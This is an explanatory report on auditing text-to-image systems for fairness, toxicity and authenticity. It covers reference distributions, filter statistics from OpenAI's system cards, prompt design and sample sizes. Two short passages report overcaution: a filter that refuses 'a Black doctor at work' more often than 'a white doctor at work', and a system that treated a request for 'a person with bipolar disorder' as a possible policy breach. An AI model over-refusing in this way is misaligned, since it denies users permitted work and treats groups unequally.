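# Fairness, toxicity and trust in text-to-image generation

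## How text-to-image systems work and where the problems enter

A text-to-image model is trained to produce an image from a written request, called the prompt. Researchers at the University of Toronto introduced the first modern one, alignDRAW, in 2015, and it produced 32-by-32-pixel images. By 2022, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion were producing images that approached the quality of photographs. Most people now use these models through products like ChatGPT, where other software may rewrite the prompt, refuse the request or block the finished image. The system is the model plus everything around it in the product.

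A prompt is short and a picture is full of detail, so the system has to fill in most of what appears, and it often does so with stereotypes. Some of its images are sexual, violent or hateful, and others pass for photographs of things that never happened. These problems matter more as use grows, and it has grown fast. When OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, users made more than 700 million images in the first week. The company reported more than 3 billion a week in September 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and 4 billion a week on 4 November 2026 (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). These figures cover only OpenAI, and they include images that other firms' software requests through its programming interface as well as those people make in a chat.

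### One prompt through a product

The prompt "a doctor at work" names an occupation but leaves open the doctor's gender, age, skin colour and country. In a study of gender, this is a neutral prompt because it doesn't specify the attribute being studied, whereas "a female doctor at work" is an explicit prompt. A system's default is what it tends to draw when the prompt leaves an attribute open.

In some products a language model first expands the request. It might turn those four words into "a photograph of a middle-aged man in a white coat, reading a chart in a bright hospital corridor", which sets the doctor's gender before the image model runs. It could also add "woman" instead, or vary the description from one request to the next. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that does more than rephrase. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document published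 with the model, the system reasons about a basic prompt and can use live web search results in producing the final image. An auditor who runs the same prompt in May and again in June may therefore get different pictures even if the image model hasn't changed.

The request also has to pass some checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives their order for the version released in September 2026. A language model first compares the request with the company's content policy and can refuse it. A separate monitoring model then inspects the text and any uploaded picture before they reach the image generator, and inspects the finished image before the user sees it. Any of these layers, together called the safety stack, can stop the process. "A doctor at work" should pass all of them.

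A text encoder first converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that the image generator can use. Prompts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The encoder learned these similarities from text people wrote, so its embedding for "doctor" may be closer to "man" than its embedding for "nurse" is, even before image generation starts. The generator turns the embedding into an image. OpenAI then adds signed metadata stating the file's origin, using an industry standard called C2PA, and hides a watermark in the pixels.

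### How the picture comes about

Two kinds of generator matter here. A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, software takes a captioned photograph and mixes it with random noise, something like the static on an old television:

noisy image = *a* × image + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

The photograph has a few speckles when *b* is small and is almost entirely noise when *b* is close to 1. The model receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption's embedding, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the model's error over a vast number of images and at every noise level. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, has the model estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, often a few dozen times. The early steps settle the layout, and the later steps settle the texture. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image,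 which another network expands into pixels at the end.

Many diffusion systems use a technique called guidance. At each step, the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. Strong guidance makes images match the prompt more closely, but also makes them more alike. It can strengthen a model's tendency to depict doctors as men, even when the training hasn't changed.

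An autoregressive image model works more like a language model. It represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, each a code for a small piece of the image, and produces them one after another. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o, it contrasted the new autoregressive model, which was part of ChatGPT itself, with DALL·E, a diffusion model. Users could now upload a photograph and ask for changes to it, so requests can involve real people's faces and bodies. The design also makes the stages described above less distinct, since a model that processes the whole conversation can itself do much of what a rewriter and a text encoder do.

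Both methods need random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting number called the seed. The seed fixes the initial noise in a diffusion model and the draws in an autoregressive model. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same image, or nearly the same one. With a new seed, the doctor may be older, a woman, or in a different room. People who run a model on their own computer can set the seed, but consumer chat products generally don't let users do this.

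When asked for a doctor at work, a model samples each image from a distribution of possible images. Suppose a system shows a man in 80% of its images for this prompt. A user who asks for four images will get four men about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A system that shows men and women equally often will still produce four men about once in sixteen tries. A screenshot of four male doctors is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a single image of a female doctor is even weaker evidence of fairness.

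### What the model learned from

The model learns this distribution in training, which begins with pairs of images and captions, mostly from the web. LAION-5B, one of the largest open collections, holds more than 5 billion pairs, scraped and filtered automatically. Companies disclose much less about their own data. For the Images 2.5 models, OpenAI lists public internet material, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It also describes filters that reduce personal information and explicit content, but gives no count of who appears in the pictures.

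Captions seldom describe what readers can see for themselves. A hospital's web page will name its surgeon but not mention that he is a man. The model still learns which visual features usually appear with the word "surgeon". If 70% of training pictures of doctors show men, a model that reproduced its data perfectly would draw men in about 70% of its pictures of doctors. If it draws men in 80% of them, the excess over its training data is called bias amplification. Whether 70% is a good target is a separate and harder question.

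Developers then tune the model on human preferences. People compare two images made from the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers can use many such choices to train a second model that predicts which images people will like, then use its scores to train the image model to produce images that score highly. The pictures become sharper and follow the prompt more closely. The image model also picks up the raters' taste in faces and bodies, so this stage, like the original data, can introduce a skew or a tendency to sexualise.

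### Three problems

A text-to-image system can depict people unfairly, for example if a hundred runs of "a doctor at work" returned ninety-five men, nearly all of them white. It can also serve some users worse than others, regardless of what it depicts. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, from December 2025, was still weak in some languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Hebrew, so a clinic in Cairo that wanted a poster in Arabic had a worse tool than a clinic in Chicago that wanted one in English.

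Toxic output is an image that is sexual, violent, hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful under a stated policy. An image of a half-undressed nurse, generated from the doctor prompt, would be toxic under most policies. The policy matters because a realistic surgical wound might be acceptable in a product for medical schools but not in one for children.

It can also be difficult to know whether an image is genuine. A picture of a doctor at work in a bombed ward, with a real hospital's name on the wall, may be a photograph, or someone may have generated it in ten seconds. OpenAI warned that the greater realism of Images 2.0 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, meaning realistic fabrications of real people, places or events, and repeated the warning for Images 2.5. An army that did bomb the ward can also exploit this doubt by calling a real photograph a fake.

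An auditor needs different evidence to assess toxicity, fairness and trust. A reviewer can often judge toxicity from one image. A skew towards male doctors can only be found by counting across many images. A filter that inspects images one at a time cannot catch it, because there is nothing wrong with any single picture of a male doctor. Whether a picture of a bombed hospital ward is genuine may depend entirely on where the file came from, rather than on anything visible in it.

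It also matters whether the user asked for the harm. When a user requests gore and gets it, the system has failed to refuse. But refusal can't prevent the harm when the request is innocent, as when a user requests a doctor and gets a half-undressed nurse. Harms from skewed defaults are almost always unrequested in this way. "Requested" here means requested by the user, who may not be the person harmed, as when a stranger uploads a woman's photograph and instructs the system to undress her.

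### A fault of the model or a fault of the system

The clearest published numbers on this distinction come from OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0. The company wrote prompts meant to provoke policy violations and generated images from them. It used an AI model to judge which images broke the rules, based on a consensus of ten judgements. It then calculated how many of those images its filters would have stopped, in both the ordinary "instant" mode and thinking mode.

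| OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images from adversarial prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, images the filters caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations left over, as a share of all images | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

Instant mode and thinking mode are about equally safe after filtering, but before filtering, instant mode produced violations more than three times as often. OpenAI says this is because training for thinking mode teaches the model to turn harmful requests into harmless images. The filters' recall, the share of truly harmful images they catch, was lower in thinking mode, yet the final output was no less safe. Recall and the violation rate before filtering are therefore each a poor guide, on their own, to what users see.

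OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and the table omits any violations that the AI judge missed. All the prompts asked for harmful content, so the results don't show how often innocent prompts, such as the one for a doctor, lead to harm. Multiplying 0.9% by 4 billion images a week would not give a valid estimate of harm in public use because, as OpenAI cautions, the test prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

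How much safety depends on the filters rather than the model also varies by subject. In later tests of Images 2.5, OpenAI found that when prompts were meant to produce sexual images, the safety stack of Sunburst, the more detailed version, blocked 89.1% of cases, and 10.4% ended in a safe picture. For hateful images, 11.9% were blocked and 87.7% ended in a safe picture. Removing the safety stack would probably worsen results far more for sexual images than for hateful ones.

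The software around an image model can introduce faults even when the model itself is sound. If a prompt rewriter keeps inserting "man", a perfectly balanced model will produce male doctors. If a filter refuses "a Black doctor at work" more often than "a white doctor at work", it is over-refusing, which means refusing requests that the policy allows, and it is doing so unequally. Retraining the image model would fix neither problem. Auditors can detect a problem by testing the product alone, but to locate its source they usually need the rewritten prompts, the refusals and some unfiltered images, which often only the company has.

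### The systems in use

Companies that rank image models mostly use blind votes. People compare two images made from the same prompt without knowing which model made which, and the votes are converted into Elo scores, as in chess. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which covers models up to September 2026, the two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, share the lead at 1195 and 1189. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 is next, followed by Grok Imagine Image 2.0 from SpaceXAI, MAI-Image-2.6 from Microsoft, Nano Banana 2 from Google and Muse Image from Meta. OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2.6, also in Sunburst and Flare versions. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, reports that ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 entered a rival ranking, Arena, in eleventh place in late November, the highest position of any Chinese model. These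 votes measure only which picture people prefer, so they don't show who appears in the pictures or what a system refuses.

The best model with downloadable weights on the Artificial Analysis list is Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, in eighteenth place at 1035. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Sunburst to it about seven times in ten, a moderate gap. Anyone who downloads such a model gets it without the company's hosted safety stack and can remove any filter that comes with it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, is last on the list at 455, and DALL·E 2 is two places above it. Many of the early bias audits examined models of that generation, so their percentages may not apply to the models that now make billions of images a week.

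## Choosing the standard for a fair set of images

An auditor needs a reference distribution, the mix of people to compare the generated images with, to judge whether those images are fair. Suppose the auditor runs the prompt "a doctor" a hundred times and finds women in 30 of the images. Women are underrepresented by 20 percentage points if the reference is half women, but overrepresented by 5 points if it is a quarter women.

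Researchers often choose a standard without defending it. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 and found precise targets, such as an even gender split, "largely undefended". *FairGen* (2025) describes a way to steer an image model towards any chosen mix, but leaves open which mix is fair because that may depend on the use. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) measures the skews and raises the question of who should decide between a 50:50 split and the actual statistics. Unlike a toolmaker, an auditor who reports a bias figure cannot leave open which mix is fair, because calculating the figure requires a standard, even if the auditor doesn't realise they have chosen one.

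### Thirty women in a hundred

In the UK, women became a majority of licensed doctors in early 2025. The General Medical Council's *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK* reports 164,440 women, or 50.04%. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counted 84,971 women among 347,772 doctors at the end of 2024, or 24.4%. So the thirty women are 20 too few by either equal shares or the British workforce, and between five and six too many by the Japanese workforce.

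The choice of job category matters as much as the choice of country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* has no single row for American doctors. In 2025 women were 25.9% of surgeons and 41.7% of "other physicians", a row that excludes radiologists and emergency doctors. In Britain, women are 57.7% of general practitioners (GPs) and 16.9% of surgeons. If most of the hundred images show someone in an operating theatre, the auditor has to decide whether to compare them with doctors or with surgeons.

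A reference still doesn't give a verdict, because no sample will match it exactly. Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, which names an ideal and measures the distance to it, from threshold fairness, which also fixes how much distance is acceptable. Most of the papers they reviewed stop at the target. *INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing image models, does set a threshold: a group's share may differ from its expected share by at most a fifth of that expected share. Applied to the thirty women, the rule gives these results:

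| Reference | Women expected per 100 | Gap | Range the rule allows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50.0 | −20.0 | 40.0 to 60.0 | Too few women |
| UK, all licensed doctors | 50.0 | −20.0 | 40.0 to 60.0 | Too few women |
| US, "other physicians" | 41.7 | −11.7 | 33.4 to 50.0 | Too few women |
| US, surgeons | 25.9 | +4.1 | 20.7 to 31.1 | Pass |
| Japan, all doctors | 24.4 | +5.6 | 19.5 to 29.3 | Too many women |
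| UK, surgeons | 16.9 | +13.1 | 13.5 to 20.3 | Too many women |

The Japanese result depends on one image, since 29 women would have passed. Men are 75.6% of Japanese doctors, so the rule allows anything from about 60 to 91 men, and the 70 men in the sample pass. The same images therefore count as biased when judged by the number of women but not by the number of men, because the rule allows a deviation of a fifth of each group's share, and the women's share is smaller. Chance alone can also move a sample of a hundred by about nine points either way, so the auditor can't distinguish this system from one that matches Japan's proportions perfectly.

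Some findings hold whichever reference the auditor picks. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared images of cleaners with an American workforce figure of 46% women. That figure averages janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% women, with maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women. The models drew women in only 8 to 20% of their images, which is below all three figures. Scoring the same images against several references takes little extra work, and a result that holds against all of them is much harder to dismiss.

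### The candidates

Equal shares are appealing largely because they need no statistics. An auditor can apply them to "a happy person", a category for which nobody has counted the men and women. They also give a system no credit for reproducing the results of past exclusion. But an even split is not entirely neutral, because it depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. *EquiSteer* (2026), another steering method, aims for equal shares of five racial classes, or 20% each. If two of those classes were merged, the target for each of the others would rise to 25%. *EquiSteer* also sets a 50% target for eyeglasses, though it is hard to see whom a different share would wrong. Smith and colleagues also point out that a system can hit 50/50 and still serve one group badly.

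An auditor can check images against the real workforce or population. Images that match it do not mislead viewers about who does a job, but they may still look very stereotyped. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of women in Finland and found that one model, Ideogram, matched the workforce in every group. Women appeared in 98.3% of its images for jobs that are more than 90% female, and in 7.6% for jobs that are less than 10% female. This is a good result if the standard is the real workforce, but near-total segregation if the standard is equal shares of women and men. Because women made up 52.6% of the images overall, an auditor who pooled all the occupations would have reported almost perfect balance.

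Comparing images with the training data measures only bias amplification. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which women made up 25% of the training images for "engineer" and about 10% of the generated ones. Developers need to know about this 15-point gap because cleaning the data alone may not remove it. But the training data is a poor standard of fairness, because a model trained on 95% male engineers would get a perfect score by drawing 95% men. Outside auditors can also rarely make this comparison for commercial systems, because companies don't publish the counts for their training images.

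Refining the workforce standard by the user's region seems sensible, but a user's location is a poor guide to what an image is for. Under this standard, a system could draw women as half the doctors for a user in Leeds and a quarter for a user in Osaka. But the user in Osaka may be illustrating an article about British hospitals, or may work for a medical school that wants more women to apply, in which case the school would get the picture it is trying to change.

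When it is clear what the user wants, that should override all of these standards. If someone types "a female surgeon", the only thing left to test is whether the system complies. Most users who type just "a doctor" have expressed no wish about gender, so the system has to guess from what users in general expect. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) found that people often considered stereotypical images closer to their expectations, so a system that follows expectations may reproduce stereotypes.

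*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a tool in which the user chooses the standard and the choice is recorded. The options are equal shares, national or global statistics, or a mix the user defines. A language model looks up the figures, cites its sources, gives a confidence score and writes prompts in the matching proportions. For "a happy person" it should report zero confidence, and the tool then uses equal shares of six skin types. A declared target can still be wrong. In the paper's illustration, the language model gives 55.2% as the white share of doctors, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 65.5% for "other physicians". The two sources may define their categories differently, but because the tool shows its figure, readers can see the discrepancy and question it.

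### Accuracy or balance

The main dispute is whether images should match the world as it is or show groups equally. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, surveyed 719 Americans on this question. Participants first estimated the gender mix of six groups, including CEOs, nurses and thieves, with other statistical questions mixed in to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then saw eleven pictures of ten people from one of those groups, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate.

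Most answers were close to what people believed about reality. Some 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated, and Richter and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because people may have forgotten their earlier answer. Only 5% wanted an even split, and 12% wanted the under-represented gender in the majority. Another 14% wanted only the dominant gender, such as ten male firefighters. The overall pattern was similar for women and men, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes.

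This is good evidence against the idea that users want parity, but weaker evidence that they want accuracy. Participants thought men made up 21% of "kindergartners", by which the paper evidently means kindergarten teachers, and they wanted about that share in the pictures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for men among preschool and kindergarten teachers is 2.9%, so a system that matched their preference would show men about seven times too often by the official count. For CEOs, participants believed that 80% were men but on average preferred about 66%, which is closer to balance.

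Preferences also do not settle what is right, as Richter and colleagues accept. They say that designers may put an ideal ahead of what users prefer, but should then be open about the value judgement. The best argument for putting an ideal first is that images influence beliefs. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's ideas of how common a group really was. If so, generated images help form the expectations that a later survey will measure, and using those expectations as the standard would be circular.

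In practice, the two standards disagree less often than the argument suggests, because they give different verdicts only when a result falls between them. If 30% of images of American physicians show women, that is too few by either standard. The same is true of the share of women among the images of scientists in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which was 1 to 18%, although women are 48% of the American workforce in that field. If 45% of the physician images showed women, the result would fall between the two standards, and an auditor should then report both and say which one suits the use. A textbook chapter on who works in medicine needs to be accurate, but a careers poster has a good reason to show more women than the workforce has.

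### Prompts that don't fit

For "German soldiers in 1943", the standard is the historical record, and equal shares of each demographic group would be absurd. In 2024, Google's Gemini drew such soldiers as ethnically diverse. The images were inaccurate, and Richter and colleagues argue that they were also morally repellent because they put members of groups that the Nazis murdered into Nazi uniform. OpenAI now tests its models for ahistorical images. Other historical prompts, such as one for a medieval market, leave more room for judgement because nobody has reliable data on who was there.

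A user who asks for "a stereotypical Frenchman" wants the beret and striped shirt that an audit would usually count as a fault. Workforce statistics can't show how many of the images should include a beret. The auditor has to judge whether the stereotype is harmless or degrading, which depends on the nationality and the details. Comparing the images with those for the plain prompt "a Frenchman" is more useful. If the two sets look the same, the system produces the stereotype even when the user doesn't ask for it.

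A single picture of one doctor can't be half female, so fairness here is a property of the process that produced the picture. A system could meet a 50% target by drawing a woman with probability one half each time. A quarter of Japan's doctors are women, but a system that always drew the most likely doctor from that workforce would produce a set with no women, even though each picture would be a reasonable guess on its own.

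Some attributes have no visible sign. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which a user asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and the system replied that the request might break its content policy. Any ordinary portrait would have been a correct answer. An auditor can't count the people with the disorder in a set of images, but can check whether the system refuses such prompts or responds with images of tears and dark rooms. Race is a milder case. Nizam and Davis argue that appearance alone doesn't reliably reveal race, so they measure skin tone, and they don't treat matching skin tone as matching race, or the reverse.

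### Kinds of harm

A reference distribution helps only with harms that can be detected by counting. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu et al., 2026) identifies five kinds of harm from gender bias in generated images. To be included, a harm had to be established in earlier scholarship, visible in studies of image models, and useful for deciding what evidence to collect.

Representational harm concerns who appears, as when nearly every doctor is a man. Stereotyping harm concerns how people appear. A set in which half the doctors are women still stereotypes them if the women always comfort children while the men operate. Dignitary harm comes from demeaning or sexualised images, and one such image can be enough. Quality-of-service harm means the system works worse for one group, for example by drawing a nurse when the user asked for a woman doctor. Downstream allocative impact covers effects on people's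 opportunities, as when a recruitment brochure leads girls to think surgery is for men.

An earlier policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), warned that stereotyped output can lead to hostility, discrimination and violence. Luna and colleagues are more careful, treating each harm as a hypothesis about a particular use rather than inferring it from a skewed count alone. That seems right, because the same count of thirty women in a hundred has different consequences in a police file than on a birthday card.

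### Fitting the audit to the use

Luna and colleagues therefore start from how the images will be used, and they classify each use by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, so the framework leaves those out. Their example of a high-risk use is police forces generating pictures of suspects. Public-facing images in media and health carry limited risk, and classroom and creative images carry minimal risk. Higher-risk uses require more kinds of evidence and fuller documentation.

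One catalogue lists 38 published ways to measure gender bias. Some methods label the gender of the people shown and compare each gender's share. Others compare the images' embeddings to find subtler associations. A third group tests what happens when people or software use the images, for instance whether a filter flags pictures of women as sexual more often than pictures of men. Of the 38 methods, 28 label gender and count, while only two measure sexualised output, so an auditor worried about dignity has far fewer to choose from.

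Auditors record their plan on a THUMB card, short for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias". The card below covers an invented but realistic case, a health service in England that generates pictures for flu vaccination posters. The EU Act wouldn't bind a British body making posters for British patients, so the tier is only a guide to how much evidence to gather. The last row isn't in the template, which requires a stated reference but doesn't set a pass mark.

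| Part of the card | Entry for the vaccination posters |
|---|---|
| Context | Staff generate posters for GP surgeries across one region. Patients of all ages see them. Limited risk. |
| Scenario and bias | Staff type "a GP giving a flu jab" and choose from the results. The system may draw men as GPs and women as nurses or patients. |
| Example of harm | Staff ask for "a woman GP" and get a nurse. |
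| Harm hypotheses | Patients rarely see women as GPs; women appear only in caring roles; requests for women GPs fail more often; women look more sexualised than men. Any effect on careers is indirect. |
| Audit strategy | Count women in images from the neutral prompt. Compare how often "a woman GP" and "a man GP" each produce a GP. Compare rates of sexualised images by gender. Record prompts, settings and labelling errors. |
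| Reference and pass mark | 57.7% women, the share among UK GPs, with 46 to 69% as a pass. Report the gap from 50% as well. |

If women made up 30% of the GPs in these images, the system would fail by a wide margin. The health service could still put up a fair set of posters, because staff choose which pictures to print. It should audit the printed set too, since staff could also make the skew worse.

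Luna and colleagues present the framework as a synthesis of earlier work and haven't yet tested it as a complete audit procedure. More fundamentally, legal tiers are a poor measure of harm. Minimal-risk uses face no specific legal duties under the Act, and limited-risk uses mainly require disclosure that AI is involved, so neither tier requires a bias audit. Yet minimal risk includes classroom pictures, which reach children while they are forming ideas about who can be a doctor. It also includes games, where Luna and colleagues note that female characters may wear less than male ones. One skewed worksheet does little damage, but a popular system can supply millions, and their combined effect is missed because each use is classified separately.

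Luna and colleagues recommend a voluntary, lighter audit for these uses, with stricter checks if the system later moves into wider or higher-stakes use. The lighter audit helps only if someone carries it out and it covers the relevant harms. Its baseline is a count of men and women, plus a check that the system follows explicit requests about gender. It tests for sexualised images only where the auditor already expects them, so a classroom tool could pass by showing equal numbers of male and female doctors, even if it put the women in sexualised clothing. An auditor can use the tiers to decide how much paperwork is needed, and choose which harms to test for based on the audience, the number of images and the worst image the system could plausibly produce.

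## Writing the prompts and drawing the sample

An auditor who has chosen a standard, such as the 57.7% of British GPs who are women, needs images to compare with it. The possible prompts and images are endless, so the auditor has to work from a small sample. The wording of the prompts, the number of prompts and the number of images per prompt limit what the audit can find.

### Templates or full scenes

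Many audits use a template such as "a photo of a [profession]" and fill in a list of jobs. Templates take little work to write, and the results are easy to compare because only the job changes. But users often ask for people doing a particular activity in a particular place, and a template this simple can't show whether the model's default depiction of a job stays the same in those scenes.

For the most stereotyped jobs, gender skew seems to persist when the prompt adds a setting. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) placed 92 professions in a bare template, in scenes that suit the job, and in scenes that don't, such as a doctor exercising in a park. In 66,240 images from four models, dancers were women at least 98% of the time and carpenters were men at least 97% of the time. The setting moved those shares by less than seven points. Kolli and colleagues also report that 93%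 of the links between a job and a visual detail stayed stable when they varied the prompt. That figure is weaker evidence, because the average detail appeared in only about 1% of images, and statistical tests seldom detect changes in something so rare.

Templates do worse when a study covers a wider range of stereotypes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated images of 246 subjects using a template, an original scene and a second scene. An AI judge looked for one of two contrasting attributes, such as "man" or "woman", and found one in 33% of images from the original scene, 25% from the template and 20% from the second scene. The attribute a subject leaned towards also changed. The squared difference between a subject's lean in the original scene and in the template averaged 0.198, about twice what chance would produce. Some of the scenes contained a cue, but the mismatch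 was only slightly smaller in those that didn't.

So an auditor can use templates to find extreme skews across many jobs, but needs scenes to estimate what users get. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on prompts ranging from "a botanist" to long descriptions written by a language model, and found that skew increased as prompts became more detailed. Short prompts sent straight to a model may therefore understate the skew in a product that adds detail to every request.

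### Neutral or explicit prompts

A neutral prompt reveals what a model generates by default, but testing whether a user can override that default takes a separate, explicit prompt. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds among its 47,040 prompts, for example "a nurse" and "a male nurse", and scores them separately, on scales that aren't comparable.

Explicit prompts can also expose side effects. Park and colleagues found that naming one attribute increased the skew in others, so that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. An auditor who checked only gender would have missed this skew. *EmergencyBias* (2026) applies the same design to behaviour, using emergency scenes with and without a stated demographic attribute to examine how models draw people reacting to danger.

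### Groups, languages and styles

An audit can't detect bias against a group it has no category for. Luo and colleagues sort faces as White, Black, East Asian or South Asian. They leave out Hispanic people, who may be of any race, because labelling them by sight would rely on stereotypes, and they leave out non-binary people for a similar reason. Explicit prompts can fill part of this gap, since an auditor can ask for "a non-binary doctor" and check for refusals or caricatures without guessing anyone's identity from a face.

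*ContextBias* and *IMPLICIT-Bench* use English prompts and mostly reflect American jobs or stereotypes. Translating the prompts doesn't solve this problem. For example, the German "ein Arzt" is grammatically masculine, so it is less neutral than "a doctor". An auditor should ask native speakers what they would type, and report the results for each language separately.

Starting every prompt with "a photo of" limits the findings to photographs, so they may not hold for clip art, comics or storyboards. If a health service prints flat cartoon posters, its auditor should request flat cartoons.

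### How many images for one prompt

For a single prompt, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of images showing, for example, a woman, and *n* is the number of images. With 20 images and *p* = 0.5, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 20), or about 22 percentage points. A system that draws women half the time could easily show them in between 28% and 72% of a sample that size. A margin of 5 points requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 images. Halving the margin always requires four times as many images.

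Published audits usually generate far fewer images. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which tests how demographic words change the objects in a picture, used 20 per condition, and *BiasConnect* (2025) used 48 per prompt.

| Images per prompt | Margin around 50% | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±35 points | Luo and colleagues |
| 10 | ±31 points | Kolli and colleagues |
| 20 | ±22 points | *When Cars Have Stereotypes* |
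| 48 | ±14 points | *BiasConnect* |
| 385 | ±5 points | |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the formula is also unreliable in small samples. If all 20 images show men, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the system never draws women. But a system that draws women 14% of the time would produce 20 men in a row about once in 20 tries. Small samples need an exact or Bayesian interval instead.

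### How many prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a system draws women across all jobs, and can generate 1,000 images. The formula above gives a margin of 3 points, but only if each image comes from a different, randomly chosen job. If the auditor instead generated 100 images for each of ten jobs, they would learn a lot about those ten, but the average could be far from the average across all jobs, because the ten might include nurses and dancers but no carpenters.

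Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for language models, and it carries over to images. With *N* prompts and *K* images for each:

variance of the average = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / *K*) / *N*

More images per prompt shrink only the second term. Suppose a job's true share of women is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The variance between prompts is then 1/12, and the average variance within a prompt is 1/6. The same 1,000 images give very different margins:

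| Prompts | Images for each | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | ±18 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3 points |

A million images of the same ten jobs would still leave a margin of 18 points. Survey statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of images per prompt and *ρ* measures how alike images from the same prompt are. In this example *ρ* is 1/3, so 100 images per prompt give a design effect of 34, and the 1,000 images give about as much precision as 29 independent ones. The margin itself is also unreliable with so few prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a language-model benchmark, puts the usual minimum for this kind of estimate at about 50 groups (here, prompts).

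Images from one prompt tend to be very similar. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) ran 100 prompts on three models. In 31.7% of the prompt-model pairs, every image showed a man, and nearly 90% of the pairs leaned clearly towards one gender. In tests of language models, this kind of similarity has a large effect on error estimates. Miller found that allowing for related questions made standard errors up to three times larger, and in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) the typical interval became about 2.3 times wider.

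Whether to generate more images per prompt or use more prompts depends on the claim. An auditor of the vaccination posters is interested in only a few requests and needs hundreds of images for each. For an overall rate, more prompts are better. Luo and colleagues, who used a very large prompt set, got nearly the same overall score from one image per prompt as from eight. To compare two systems, an auditor should run the same prompts on both and analyse the difference prompt by prompt. Miller shows that this usually reduces the error.

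None of this helps if the prompts are unrepresentative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, requires any safety claim to rest on test inputs that match those in real use. A random sample of users' actual requests would be ideal, but usually only the company has them. Some researchers search for bad cases instead. In a user study with 1,200 responses, people consistently judged images from prompts found by *MineTheGap* (2025) as more biased than images from random prompts. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also searches for wordings that increase gender skew, though in scenes with several people it raised the share of male faces only from 61% to 64%. Such searches can show that a problem exists, but they can't measure how often users encounter it.

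### Defaults and requests in the same scene

*IMPLICIT-Bench* also selects its prompts for bias, and it tests both the default and the explicit request in the same scene. Dai and colleagues started from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of stereotypes that people wrote as sentence pairs, and used a language model to turn each stereotype into three prompts. For the stereotype that movers are men, the neutral prompt is "a mover helping with relocation", the stereotype prompt adds "man", and the anti-stereotype prompt adds "woman".

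This produced 4,705 candidate triplets. Qwen-Image generated three images for each prompt, and two AI judges scored every image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. Dai and colleagues kept the 1,831 triplets for which at least one judge scored the neutral images closer to the stereotype images than to the anti-stereotype ones. For example, they would keep a triplet if one judge gave the neutral images a 4, the stereotype images a 5 and the anti-stereotype images a 1.

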